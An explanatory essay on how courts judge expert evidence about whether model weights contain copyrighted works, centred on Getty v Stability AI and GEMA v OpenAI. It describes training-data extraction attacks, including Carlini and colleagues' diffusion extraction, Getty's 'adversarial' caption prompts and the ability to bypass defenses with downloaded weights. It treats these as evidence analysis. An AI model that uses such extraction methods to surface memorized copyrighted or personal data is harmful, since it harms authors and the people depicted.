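# How courts and regulators judge expert evidence about what neural network weights contain

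## What it means for weights to contain a work, and how courts hear experts

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Engineers set these numbers by running a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them using a collection of examples, such as photographs with captions or billions of pages of text. Copyright law gives authors control over copies of their works, and data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves. Both have therefore raised the same technical question of whether trained weights can hold a particular photograph, song, book or personal detail.

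In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether model weights contain copyrighted works. On November 4, the High Court of Justice in England ruled in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion store none of the photographs in dispute. On November 11, a regional court in Munich (LG München I) ruled in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that two OpenAI language models contain the lyrics of nine German songs. Undated case notes from the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* and *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, list both rulings as under appeal.

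Some of the conflict comes from what the parties chose to argue. Getty Images, a picture agency, did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, while GEMA, the society that manages music rights in Germany, made that claim about the lyrics and brought chat transcripts to support it. The parties in such cases also use "contain" and "memorize" in different senses, and English, German and American courts each get technical facts from experts in their own way.

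### How training sets the weights

The two sides' experts in the London case agreed on a primer on training for the judge. Training starts from random weights. For a model like Stable Diffusion, the software compresses each training image into a smaller numerical form and adds random noise, and the network estimates that noise. The software uses the error in the estimate to calculate a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would reduce the error fastest. It adds up the gradients for a small group of images (a batch), moves the weights one step in the combined direction, and repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through the collection is an epoch, and training may run for several epochs.

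The effect of a single image on the weights therefore depends on the other images. When many images share a pattern, they change the same weights in the same direction and the model learns the pattern. When an image has nothing in common with the rest, no other image reinforces its effect, and the others in its batch may counteract it. The experts presumed that when one image does leave its own mark on the weights, the main cause is duplication, through several copies in the collection or too many training epochs, combined with features that fit poorly with anything else in the collection. Both sides' experts agreed that a deep network can generalize and memorize at the same time, with most of its weights representing general patterns and some representing individual items, although litigants often present "the model learns patterns" and "the model memorizes works" as rival theories.

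A language model predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are the units the model reads and writes, each a word or part of a word. Software first splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The lyrics of a popular song appear on many websites in nearly the same form, so training repeats this adjustment for them many times.

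### From one token to a whole passage

The LG München I described how the finished model answers a prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the network computes a raw score for each candidate next token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 100 percent. A selection rule then picks one token, the software appends it to the sequence, and the network processes the whole sequence again to produce the next token. This repeats until the answer is complete.

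The selection rule affects what text the model produces. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Under sampling, it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent, and top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens.

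From these steps follows the number on which much of the expert evidence rests. The generation probability of a passage is the chance that a model, given a certain prompt, produces that exact sequence of tokens. It is the product of the next-token probabilities:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = q(y₁ | prompt) × q(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | prompt, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the passage, and each q is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities does not assume that the tokens are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier tokens.

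A passage of 50 tokens is perhaps 35 or 40 English words. If each token has a probability of 0.99 given the tokens before it, the passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and the model will produce it in about three attempts out of five. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, and someone who sampled a million times a second would wait about 36 years, on average, to see it once. A single unlikely token also lowers the probability sharply. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.01, the passage has a probability of about 0.006.

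An expert who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the figure without waiting 36 years. The expert feeds in the passage, notes the probability of each token in turn, and multiplies these probabilities together. This measures the model, and it works even if the model never outputs the passage.

The formula also links generation to training, because the error that training reduces for a given text is minus the logarithm of this same product, calculated over that text. Training thus consists of making the training texts more probable. Memorization results from the same process when it raises the probability of one particular text well above what general knowledge of the language would give it.

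Every such number depends on the weights, the prompt and the selection rule together. If each token in the passage with probabilities of 0.5 is also the most probable candidate at its step, greedy decoding will produce the passage every time, while sampling from the same weights will practically never produce it. In the Munich case, GEMA argued that the randomness in ChatGPT's answers is a design choice applied after the model has finished its computation, while OpenAI denied that its technology has any separate selection stage of that kind. An expert who reports that a model "can" or "cannot" produce a text tells the court little without also specifying the prompt and the selection rule.

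### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has memorized a piece of training data when its weights encode that specific piece, beyond general patterns. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives lawyers a definition with four elements. Someone must be able to reconstruct the material from the model, the result must be a nearly exact copy, it must cover a substantial portion of the original, and the original must be one particular item in the training data. The paper distinguishes memorization from extraction and regurgitation, which happen later, when the model runs. Extraction is deliberately getting a model to reproduce memorized training data. Regurgitation is the reproduction of training data in an output, whether or not the user sought it. Every successful extraction is therefore also a regurgitation, but if a user asks an innocent question and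 receives three paragraphs of someone's article, that is regurgitation without extraction.

Memorization happens during training, and an output can only reveal it. In Munich, OpenAI argued instead that researchers use the word only for a model's ability to generate content identical to its training data, which would make memorization the same as regurgitation. If that were right, there would be no memorization to find in the weights before someone entered a prompt. The Munich judges agreed that memorization is a state of the weights, but their wording is stricter than Cooper and Grimmelmann's. They referred to a complete takeover of the training data into the parameters, while the essay requires only a substantial portion.

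After The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over copied articles, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the prompt was to blame. He wrote that with enough measuring and translating, one can read the day's lead article off a toothpick, and asked why one shouldn't then sue the toothpick company. Cooper and Grimmelmann replied that a model is not neutral in the way a toothpick is, because it generates some outputs much more readily than others. The arithmetic supports their reply. A toothpick suits every article equally well, so the instructions for reading one off it must contain all the information in the article. When a short opening line leads a model to one particular fifty-token continuation three times out of five, out of all the possible continuations, the output contains far more information than the user supplied. The rest must come from the weights, either because they encode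 the passage or because the passage is so conventional that any competent model would predict it.

Cowen's complaint does hold when the prompt contains the text. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to repeat passages given in the prompt. The model repeated passages from outside its training data just as often as passages from inside it. Such output shows that the model can copy from its prompt, but it is not evidence of memorization.

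Cooper and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and examine, show how a model can memorize text that it almost never outputs. For each book, they estimated how probable a 50-token passage must be before ordinary predictability is no longer a good explanation for that probability. They set this threshold by measuring passages from a comparable book that the model had never seen. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, and even the highest corresponds to an average probability of only about 0.38 per token. If the model gave every token in a passage from one of these books a probability of 0.5, the whole passage would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, nearly a million times the highest threshold. That result would support the conclusion that the weights encode the passage, but no realistic amount of sampling would produce it. Cooper and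 colleagues therefore call a passage "extractable" only if the comparison supports a claim of memorization and the model is nearly certain to generate the passage within a realistic number of attempts.

### Four claims that need separate proof

Arguments about what a model contains tend to slide between four statements.

1. The work was in the training data.
2. The weights encode the work.
3. Someone can make the model output the work.
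4. Users do receive the work.

Whether a work was in the training data is a question about what the developer did, and the best evidence is the developer's own records or an admission. In Munich, nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. Proof of training does not settle whether the weights encode the work, because models memorize only some of their training data. But proof that the weights encode a work is also proof that the model was trained on it or a near-duplicate, because a model cannot memorize text it was not trained on. The copy may have come from anywhere; a developer who never visited a songwriter's own website may still have collected the song from fan pages.

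The Llama passages show that weights can encode a text with no practical prospect of the model outputting it, and the repeat-after-me prompt shows that a model can output a text its weights do not encode. A failed attempt at extraction therefore proves little. Cooper and colleagues write that failure to extract a sequence is not evidence that it was absent from the training data. Nor does it show that the weights lack the sequence, since another prompt or selection rule might have done better. Defendants have good reason to blur this point. Claimants have good reason to make the opposite mistake and treat any matching output as proof of storage, without asking how likely the match was for a text the model had never seen.

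What users receive from a commercial service depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. That software can refuse certain prompts or check answers against a database of protected works before anyone reads them. In London, Getty Images abandoned its claim over the images that Stable Diffusion had generated, partly because the developer, Stability AI, had by then blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples. Blocking those prompts did not change the model's weights. In a separate case, The New York Times showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, continuing its articles for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that this was "not typical or allowed user activity". That may well be true, and logs of real conversations could test it, but how people typically use the service does not show what GPT-4's weights encode.

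Different legal claims require proof of different facts. A claim that the developer copied works to train a model requires proof only of what went into the training data. A claim that the model is itself a copy depends on what the weights encode. Damages for lost sales depend largely on what output reaches users.

### How three legal systems hear technical evidence

In England each side normally calls its own expert, with the court's permission, under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules. The expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party paying them. Judges also press the experts to narrow their differences before trial. In the Getty case, Professor Hany Farid of Berkeley gave evidence for the agency and Professor Thomas Brox of Freiburg for Stability AI. They signed a joint statement of what they agreed on. The judge then asked them for a list of their disagreements,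 but the list they produced mostly recorded further agreement. She found that Stability AI's side had failed to show Professor Brox some evidence that could have been relevant to his opinions, but she did not think this damaged his testimony. She noted that under cross-examination he readily accepted sound propositions, whichever side they helped.

This arrangement produces clear, reliable explanations of how a technology works, but it is worse at answering questions that neither party has raised. The High Court of Justice accepted unchallenged expert views and decided only the issues still in dispute at the end of the trial. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images. Getty Images did not allege that this had happened to any of its own photographs, so the court had no reason to examine whether it had.

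In German civil cases, section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO) has the court freely weigh the entire hearing and the evidence, then decide whether it is convinced that a fact is true. The standard is high in principle. The Federal Court of Justice has long required a degree of certainty that is usable in practical life and silences doubt without excluding it altogether. When the judges lack the technical knowledge, they can appoint an expert, either at a party's request or on their own initiative. A report that a party commissions privately counts as part of that party's argument.

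A dispute may never reach an expert, because a German court first asks whether a fact is properly in dispute. The court treats an allegation as admitted unless the other side contests it, and a more detailed allegation requires a more detailed denial. When only one party knows the facts, that party can have a "secondary burden" to explain what happened, even though the other side must still prove the point. A bare denial then has no effect. This rule is important in disputes over models because Germany has no general equivalent of the disclosure by which English and American litigants obtain each other's documents.

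GEMA argued that when lyrics go into a system and the same lyrics come out, experience shows that the system has stored them. It said this should count as prima facie proof, particularly because everything in between takes place on OpenAI's side. OpenAI replied that experience supports no such rule, and that it owed no further explanation because it had described at length how its models work. The LG München I reached its conclusion more directly, by comparing the lyrics with the outputs. It took into account how simple the prompts were and how long and complex the lyrics were, and it relied on published research, including Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay. Its reasoning on memorization cites no report from a court-appointed expert. It is fair to question whether a comparison by judges is enough to support that conclusion, since much depends on how predictable a text was to begin with.

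American federal courts, like English courts, let the parties supply the experts, but they do not impose the overriding duty that English courts do. Instead, the judge screens expert testimony before a jury may hear it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is, more likely than not, the product of reliable methods reliably applied. Judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do. Excluding an expert can end a case, because a claimant with no other evidence of memorization may lose on summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court gives when no material fact is in genuine dispute.

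In all three systems, the party alleging infringement must prove copying. English and American civil courts ask whether copying is more likely than not, while German courts require conviction in the sense just described. A claimant whose extraction attempts fail may therefore lose for lack of proof even if the weights do encode the work. The developer generally bears the burden of proving a defense. In Munich, OpenAI had to prove its contention that the lyrics had been freely available online with the rightsholders' consent. In the United States, a developer that pleads fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, must establish it.

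## Getty Images v Stability AI in the English High Court

Getty Images sued Stability AI in January 2023, accusing it of scraping millions of photographs from Getty's websites and copying them to train Stable Diffusion. Getty abandoned that claim shortly before closing submissions in June 2025. It acknowledged that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law covers only copying done there. Stability AI admitted that at least some of Getty's pictures were used in the training, but had always maintained that the training ran on Amazon's servers abroad. Getty dropped its claims over generated images and database rights at the same time.

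The remaining copyright claim concerned the finished model. Under sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing or distributing an "article" that they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Lawyers call this secondary infringement because it covers people who deal in copies that someone else may have made. Under section 27(3), an article made abroad and imported into the UK is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Stability AI had trained the model abroad, but Getty argued that the same training in Britain would have infringed copyright by copying the photographs, so the weights were infringing copies when British users downloaded them.

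This argument did not depend on what the weights contain, and Getty conceded that they store none of its photographs. Near the start of her High Court ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith recorded that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them. She repeated this when she reached the copyright claim, and treated it as common ground that the weights do not store the visual information in the works. Her finding that the model stores none of the photographs therefore rests on what both sides accepted, not on a choice between competing evidence. Because of the concession, Getty did not have to prove, for each photograph, what the model had memorized.

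### How a diffusion model makes a picture

In training, Stable Diffusion's main network learns to estimate the noise that software has added to a compressed image. To generate a new image, the software starts with random noise in the same compressed form, known as latent space. A text encoder, itself a trained network, converts the user's prompt into numbers that represent its meaning. The main network uses those numbers to estimate the noise in the compressed image, and the software removes some of it. After a set number of these steps, a decoder expands the result into a grid of pixels.

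Generating a picture uses the weights but none of the training images. The result also depends on the starting noise, which the software produces from a number called the seed. A user who repeats a prompt with the same seed gets practically the same picture. Changing the seed normally produces a different picture that fits the same description. But if the weights have memorized one picture in connection with a caption, many different seeds can produce nearly the same picture. An expert can look for this by comparing outputs, without examining the weights.

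### What the experts measured

The judge found no substantive conflict between Professor Farid, Getty's expert, and Professor Brox, Stability AI's expert, on anything still in dispute. The most concrete evidence on whether the weights store training images was a calculation by Brox, who helped create the type of network that Stable Diffusion uses to estimate noise. LAION-5B, the collection Stability AI's training sets came from, takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights of Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 1.4 fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. Brox concluded that the weights cannot store all the training images.

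Anyone could download the weights of most versions of the model, so both sides' experts could in principle have examined the network's internal values. Of the versions tested, only 1.6 was available solely through Stability AI's own services. But the experiments described in the judgment all consisted of entering prompts and looking at the resulting pictures. They concerned Getty's watermark, the grey banner across its preview images, because Getty was separately suing for trade mark infringement.

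Farid and Getty's solicitors prompted seven versions of the model. Some prompts were captions copied from Getty's websites, some were the same captions reworded by ChatGPT, and others were made up, such as "Vector art spaceship". Captions copied word for word produced watermarks, often distorted, in all five versions from 1.2 to 2.1, while "vector art" prompts did so only in versions 1.2 to 1.4. The two later versions, XL and 1.6, produced none in 2,600 attempts, although they produced four watermarked images in a separate set of Getty's experiments. Stability AI instead took 1,000 random prompts written by real users, generated 4,000 images from each of four versions, and found no watermarks.

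The experts agreed that neither side's results gave the probability of a watermark in ordinary use. Getty's prompts probably overestimated it, because captions from Getty's site were more likely to trigger what the model had learned from Getty's pictures. The random prompts probably underestimated it, partly because they came from users who leaned towards art. Brox described Getty's tests as an "adversarial attack" but accepted them as valid "proof of existence", meaning that some prompts could produce watermarks. Farid agreed that working out a probability would take far more prompts and images. They differed mainly in emphasis. Farid thought that pasting in a stock-photo caption was not an unusual way to use an image generator, but he conceded in cross-examination that his example was not a verbatim caption.

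For the trade mark claim, the court needed only to find that at least one British user had probably received an image with a watermark from each version in dispute. The judge found this for several early versions, partly because real users had posted examples online. Getty won findings of trade mark infringement that Popple and Acton (2026) call "limited and historic".

This evidence was also relevant to memorization, though nobody used it that way in the copyright claim. The experts agreed that the model produces the watermark because its training images contained it, and the judge accepted memorization as the cause. She also inferred that Stability AI had removed watermarked images from the training data before releasing version XL, which is consistent with later versions rarely producing the mark. But a model can memorize a watermark that appears on many photographs without memorizing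 any of the photographs. The experts explained that if the mark had appeared only on one heavily duplicated image, the model would have memorized the whole image.

### The extraction experiment of 2023

Researchers had already shown that Stable Diffusion could memorize whole images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues selected the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data, on the theory that a model is most likely to memorize the images it is trained on most often. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 images from different random starts, about 175 million in all.

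For each caption, the researchers then used software to measure how far the generated images were from one another and flag groups that were nearly identical. They compared the flagged images with the training images. By a strict numerical measure of distance, 94 were near-copies, and inspection by eye brought the total to 109. These near-copies included photographs of identifiable people and trademarked logos. In the best-known example, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, produced the portrait that appeared under her name in the training data.

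The experiment recovered about one image for every 3,200 captions, even though the captions belonged to the most duplicated images. This is strong evidence that the model rarely memorized whole images. But it does not establish a rate for the entire training set, because the researchers chose the images most likely to have been memorized. It also does not set an upper limit on what the weights encode. The evidence that the model memorized the recovered images is much stronger than a single chance resemblance would be, because the software started from fresh random noise each time and the short captions could not have supplied the details of a particular photograph.

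*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) summarizes later research as finding that the nature of the training captions notably influences how likely a model is to reproduce its training images. The paper also notes that defenses applied while a model is generating images do not weaken its extraction method when the attacker has the full weights. This affects how much Getty gained when Stability AI blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples. A company can block prompts on its own service, but people who have downloaded the weights run the model on their own computers and can change the code.

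In their joint statement to the court, the experts cited "the Carlini study" on the memorization of images that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data. Brox also compared Getty's watermark tests with the study's method. Both references appear in the trade mark part of the judgment. The judge does not mention the study or its results in the reasoning on copyright.

### Why an intangible model can be an "article" but not an "infringing copy"

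Stability AI's first defense was that an "article" must be a physical object, like the shoes people import or the books they possess, and that a set of numbers sent over the internet is only information. Getty replied that "article" is a broad word, as in a news article. The judge thought the word had little fixed meaning of its own, so she looked at its context. Sections 22 and 23 refer to an article that is an infringing copy, and section 17 of the same Act defines copying to include "storing the work in any medium by electronic means".

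In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape. The judge held that it now includes cloud storage, following the principle that courts normally read a statute in light of later technology. If only physical objects counted, she reasoned, authors would lose protection whenever someone made and traded copies electronically. She therefore decided this point against Stability AI, holding that an electronic copy held in an intangible medium could be an infringing copy, and so an article.

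Stability won on whether the model was an "infringing copy". Getty relied on the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by whether making the article involved infringement and does not expressly refer to what the article contains. It also relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's copyrighted data for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie had ruled that the chip was an infringing copy during that time, and had written that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Getty argued that the photographs were likewise copied while making the model, so the model became an infringing copy as soon as it existed.

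Mrs Justice Joanna Smith instead read the earlier case as meaning that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held Sony's data. She concluded that an article need not keep the copy but must have contained one at some point. By paragraph 599 of the judgment, this had narrowed the dispute to whether an article can be an infringing copy if making it involved infringing copies but it never contained or stored any.

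In paragraph 600 she answered that it cannot. Exposure to the photographs during training had altered the weights, but she wrote that at the end of the process "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The copies made during training were in Amazon's storage and in the memory of the training processors. In her view, the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She added that the relevant act of "making" is producing the final record of the weights, which is what enters the country, and not the process that worked out their values.

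Getty's reading has some support in the wording of section 27, which defines an infringing copy by how it was made. But under that reading, any model trained abroad on unlicensed works could become an infringing copy of all of them on arrival in Britain, even if it had memorized none. Stability AI called this interpretation "exorbitant". The judge's reading keeps the ordinary meaning of "copy", but it allows a developer to copy works abroad and then send the resulting model to British users. Getty's counsel pressed this objection, and the judge answered that Parliament cannot have meant the rule to cover something that is not a copy.

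### How far "does not store" reaches

The agreed evidence supports "does not store" as a statement about the training collection as a whole, but not about every image in it. In their joint statement, the experts wrote that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". The judge summarized this more broadly, saying that Stable Diffusion "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". But the experts had also agreed that a network can use part of its weights to memorize individual images, and that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies.

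Brox's calculation has the same limit. Dividing 220 terabytes by the 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B gives an average of about 38 kilobytes per image. At that size, a 3.44-gigabyte file could hold at most about 90,000 images, or fewer than one in 60,000, which rules out wholesale storage. But the 109 images that Carlini and colleagues recovered would need only about four megabytes, or roughly 0.1 percent of the file. This comparison shows only that the size of the file does not prevent the network from memorizing a few images. It does not measure how much of the network those images occupy, because networks do not store images as separate files.

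A compressed photograph is regarded as a copy even though it holds numbers from which software can rebuild the pixel values, rather than a list of the values themselves. This weakens one possible defence of the broader statement, that a memorized image is not "stored" because no part of the weights holds its pixels. Scholars dispute whether the law should treat weights in the same way as compressed photographs, and the judge did not have to settle the question for any particular memorized image.

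She wrote that there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's own works. That was a fair description of the case at the end of the trial, since Getty had stopped alleging memorization of its works, but it does not mean that anyone had tested the photographs and found nothing. A test would have been practical, because Getty had named 17 works and Stability AI had agreed not to dispute their use in training several versions of the model. Generating 500 images per caption, as Carlini and colleagues did, would have produced 8,500 images, about half as many as Stability AI generated from random prompts while looking for watermarks. A negative result would not have proved that the weights encode none of the works, but it would have given the court some evidence about them.

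The concession therefore limits the ruling's value to AI developers. A point that the parties merely assumed does not bind later English courts, so another claimant could try to prove that a model has memorized a particular photograph. That claimant could use much of this judgment, because on the judge's reasoning an intangible article that contains a copy can be an infringing copy. She also found, in case a higher court disagrees with her main conclusion, that downloading the weights to a computer in the UK counts as importing them. Using the model through Stability AI's website does not count, because the weights stay on servers abroad. A week later, the Munich court considered a claim that song lyrics had been memorized, and it found for the claimant.

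### The appeal

On December 16, 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal against her decision on secondary infringement but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* quotes her as saying that Getty's appeal had "a real prospect of success" and concerned a question of statutory interpretation "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". Tobitt (2025) reported that she also thought the answer could have "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software more generally. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she had wording added to her order stating that Getty had withdrawn its primary copyright case and that the court had not ruled on it.

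In *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, published on or before November 9, 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons wrote that Getty would put its case to the Court of Appeal "this week". The High Court's reading of "infringing copy" stands until the Court of Appeal gives judgment.

The law firm Mills & Reeve expected the appeal to address both whether an infringing copy must be an actual copy and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contains none. Getty lost on the first question. The second would be much harder for Getty to raise, because it conceded the point at trial and English appeal courts are reluctant to hear a new argument that would have required different evidence there. If Getty wins on the first question, a model trained abroad on unlicensed works could infringe in Britain without having memorized any of them. If it loses, the next claimant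 will have to prove that the weights contain a copy of its work.

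## GEMA v OpenAI in Munich: song lyrics

The music rights society GEMA sued two companies in the OpenAI group, one Irish and one American, on November 13, 2024, according to MediaLaws' *Gema v. OpenAI*. It accused them of copying the lyrics of nine German songs, both inside their language models and in ChatGPT's answers. To prove that the models contained the lyrics, GEMA relied on little more than the chatbot's answers. A year later, the LG München I ruled largely in GEMA's favor. It ordered OpenAI to stop both kinds of copying and to disclose how much it had used the lyrics and what it had earned from them. It also held OpenAI liable for damages, without yet fixing an amount. The court rejected GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing garbled lyrics to them.

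### The chat transcripts

The songs, all well known in Germany, are the pop hits "Atemlos" and "36 Grad", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and "Bochum", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", the rock song "Junge", and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. GEMA's lawyers asked for the lyrics in everyday German, with questions that translate as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?", "Who wrote the lyrics?" and "What is the chorus of [song title]?", and then requested the first and second verses. They used several accounts and put the questions to ChatGPT with the GPT-4 model and to custom assistants built on the newer GPT-4o. For each song they filed screenshots of one conversation and a side-by-side comparison with the original lyrics. Further screenshots show variations, such as asking for the guitar chords and then for the words.

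A chatbot that can search the web may copy lyrics from a web page, in which case a match is not evidence of what the weights contain. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search in the custom assistants, and the LG München I recorded that both sides agreed no search took place in any of the disputed chats. OpenAI also did not dispute that the lyrics were in the training data, or that its models at least occasionally produce text partly identical to their training data. The parties still disagreed about what the matches prove.

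For five of the songs, the answers reproduced so much of the lyrics that the judges had no doubt the originals were recognizable. For the other four, the answers reproduced shorter passages and also contained made-up lines.

| Song | Part that matched word for word | Length |
|---|---|---|
| "Männer" | First four lines of the first verse | 15 words |
| "36 Grad" | Chorus | 25 words |
| "Es schneit" | Chorus, apart from punctuation and the spelling of one word | 34 words |
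| "Über den Wolken" | First verse and chorus | 74 words |

### From matching words to the weights

The court's reasoning had five steps.

1. Published research has established that models can memorize training data and that people can extract it.
2. The nine lyrics were in the training data of both models.
3. Simple questions, containing nothing of the lyrics beyond the title, produced recognizable versions of them.
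4. The lyrics are too long and complex for chance to explain the match.
5. The weights therefore contain the lyrics in a form that the models can reproduce.

OpenAI disputed the third step, arguing that GEMA had provoked the answers. To show how easily a user can do this, it wrote a puzzle of 13 tasks with one-word answers. The tasks included finding another way to say "without breath", multiplying six by six and, last, giving the usual name of an electrical device with blades that moves air. Strung together, the 13 answers formed lines from "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The LG München I thought the example supported GEMA, and it was right. The model could solve the puzzle with general knowledge alone because OpenAI had included a clue to every word, whereas GEMA's questions supplied only a title.

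OpenAI also objected that GEMA had tested its prompts repeatedly and had instructed the custom assistants to act as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. The judges answered both objections by pointing out how simple the questions were. This is a good answer to the objection about the instruction, because the instruction may make a model more likely to recite lyrics but does not supply any. Repeated testing is harder to dismiss this way, since each extra attempt raises the odds of a match by chance. The judges did not say how many attempts GEMA had made.

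The LG München I used research papers that GEMA had filed as exhibits instead of an expert of its own. It cited a 2021 study of language models by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that memorization occurs. It cited a 2024 study of code-writing models by Yang and colleagues for a likely cause, duplication in the training data, and for ways to detect memorization. If the training data is known, one can compare it with sufficiently long outputs from simple prompts. Otherwise, one can measure the probability the model assigns to each token. The court cited Cooper and Grimmelmann to rule out chance.

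The court used the 2021 study again to establish fault. Carlini and colleagues had confirmed with OpenAI that more than 600 of the samples they extracted came word for word from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The judges concluded that OpenAI had known about memorization since that study and had been at least negligent. The study was sound evidence of what OpenAI knew, but a study of GPT-2 or of code-writing models cannot establish that GPT-4 memorized "Männer". The court relied on its own comparison of the lyrics and the answers for that finding.

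Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that all the evidence concerned what ChatGPT can output, "plus some assumptions" about what this reveals about its parameters. That is accurate, but the objection is weaker than it sounds. Both sides accepted that no web search had taken place, so the words could only have come from the weights or the prompt. Nobody could predict 74 consecutive words of "Über den Wolken" from its title, so the weights must encode them. The objection is stronger when a match is short enough to be predictable.

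### Testing the shortest matches

A court relying on a short match needs to rule out that a capable model could have worked out the words from the title and the conventions of German pop music, without having seen the song. The Munich court (LG München I) mentioned "statistical regularities" along with chance, but ruled them out only because the lyrics were long and complex. The match for "Männer" is neither long nor complex. Four of its 15 words are the title word ("men"), which begins every line and was already in the question.

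If a model without "Männer" in its weights always began a line with the title and had an even chance of guessing each of the other 11 words, it would produce the passage about once in 2,000 attempts (2¹¹). With a one-in-four chance per word, which is still generous for a word like "Geborgenheit" (a feeling of safety), it would succeed about once in four million attempts. In the chorus of "36 Grad", the title accounts for four of the 25 words, and even odds on the other 21 would give one success in about two million attempts. These figures are illustrative, because nobody measured how predictable the lyrics are, but they suggest that the evidence for "36 Grad" is strong and that "Männer" is a closer case, particularly if GEMA tried many songs and sued over the ones the model reproduced. OpenAI did complain that GEMA had deliberately picked a small part of its repertoire, but it was arguing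 that the lawsuit was abusive.

Two features of the evidence help GEMA more than the judges acknowledged. First, the made-up lines suggest that a model drawing on general knowledge of songwriting, rather than reproducing the real text, writes plausible but wrong lyrics. Second, GEMA filed further answers for all nine songs. If a model would produce the same four lines by fluke once in 2,000 attempts, the chance of it doing so in two chats with independent random draws is one in four million. The LG München I cited the further answers only to show that the lyrics could be reproduced more than once, and did not record which lines came back.

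The court could have had better evidence. According to the LG München I, developers using OpenAI's API can request token probabilities. GEMA asserted that these were often close to 100 percent for memorized text, but the judgment contains no figures for the nine songs. An expert could have recorded the probabilities for those songs, then repeated the questions for similar songs released after OpenAI had trained the models, as a matched control. Researchers have measured false positives on short passages in comparable ways, but the judges had no such rate.

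The short matches do not support the court's statement that the lyrics had entered the parameters "completely". A model that produces the opening of "Männer" and then gets the rest wrong may have memorized only those four lines, perhaps because many web pages quote them. GEMA argued that the models held the full text and that random token selection had corrupted the output. This can happen, because one unlikely token can push a model off a memorized text, and each later token then depends on the mistake. But to show that it had happened here, GEMA would have needed the probabilities that the models assigned to the real second verse.

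Wyczik (2025) asks in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* whether a 25-word chorus or a few lines is enough evidence to call the model a copy. Legally, a complete match mattered less than the court's wording suggests, because the judges held that even the 15 words from "Männer" were protected by copyright on their own, and GEMA's claim covered the lyrics "in whole or in part". Conventus Law reports that the same chamber relaxed the word "completely" in its later ruling on music.

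### OpenAI's learned patterns and the phrase "in any form"

OpenAI's main defense was that no identifiable group of numbers in the weights represents a particular text, such as a song's lyrics. It said that the weights reflect relationships between tokens learned from the entire training set, and that a sequence of words acquires a probability only when the model processes a prompt. OpenAI concluded that the user makes any resulting copy, because the user's prompt starts the process and shapes the answer.

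The LG München I held that this made no legal difference, though much of it is a fair description of how a language model works. The EU's copyright directive of 2001 gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if people can perceive the work from it, directly or with technical help. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is a copy of a recording even though compression discards part of the sound. They also compared them to a type of JPEG file in which the information about an image is scattered. On this view, it does not matter that the weights fix the lyrics only as probability values, and a claimant need not identify which weights hold a song. As Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates the ruling, "it can remain open how memorization works in detail".

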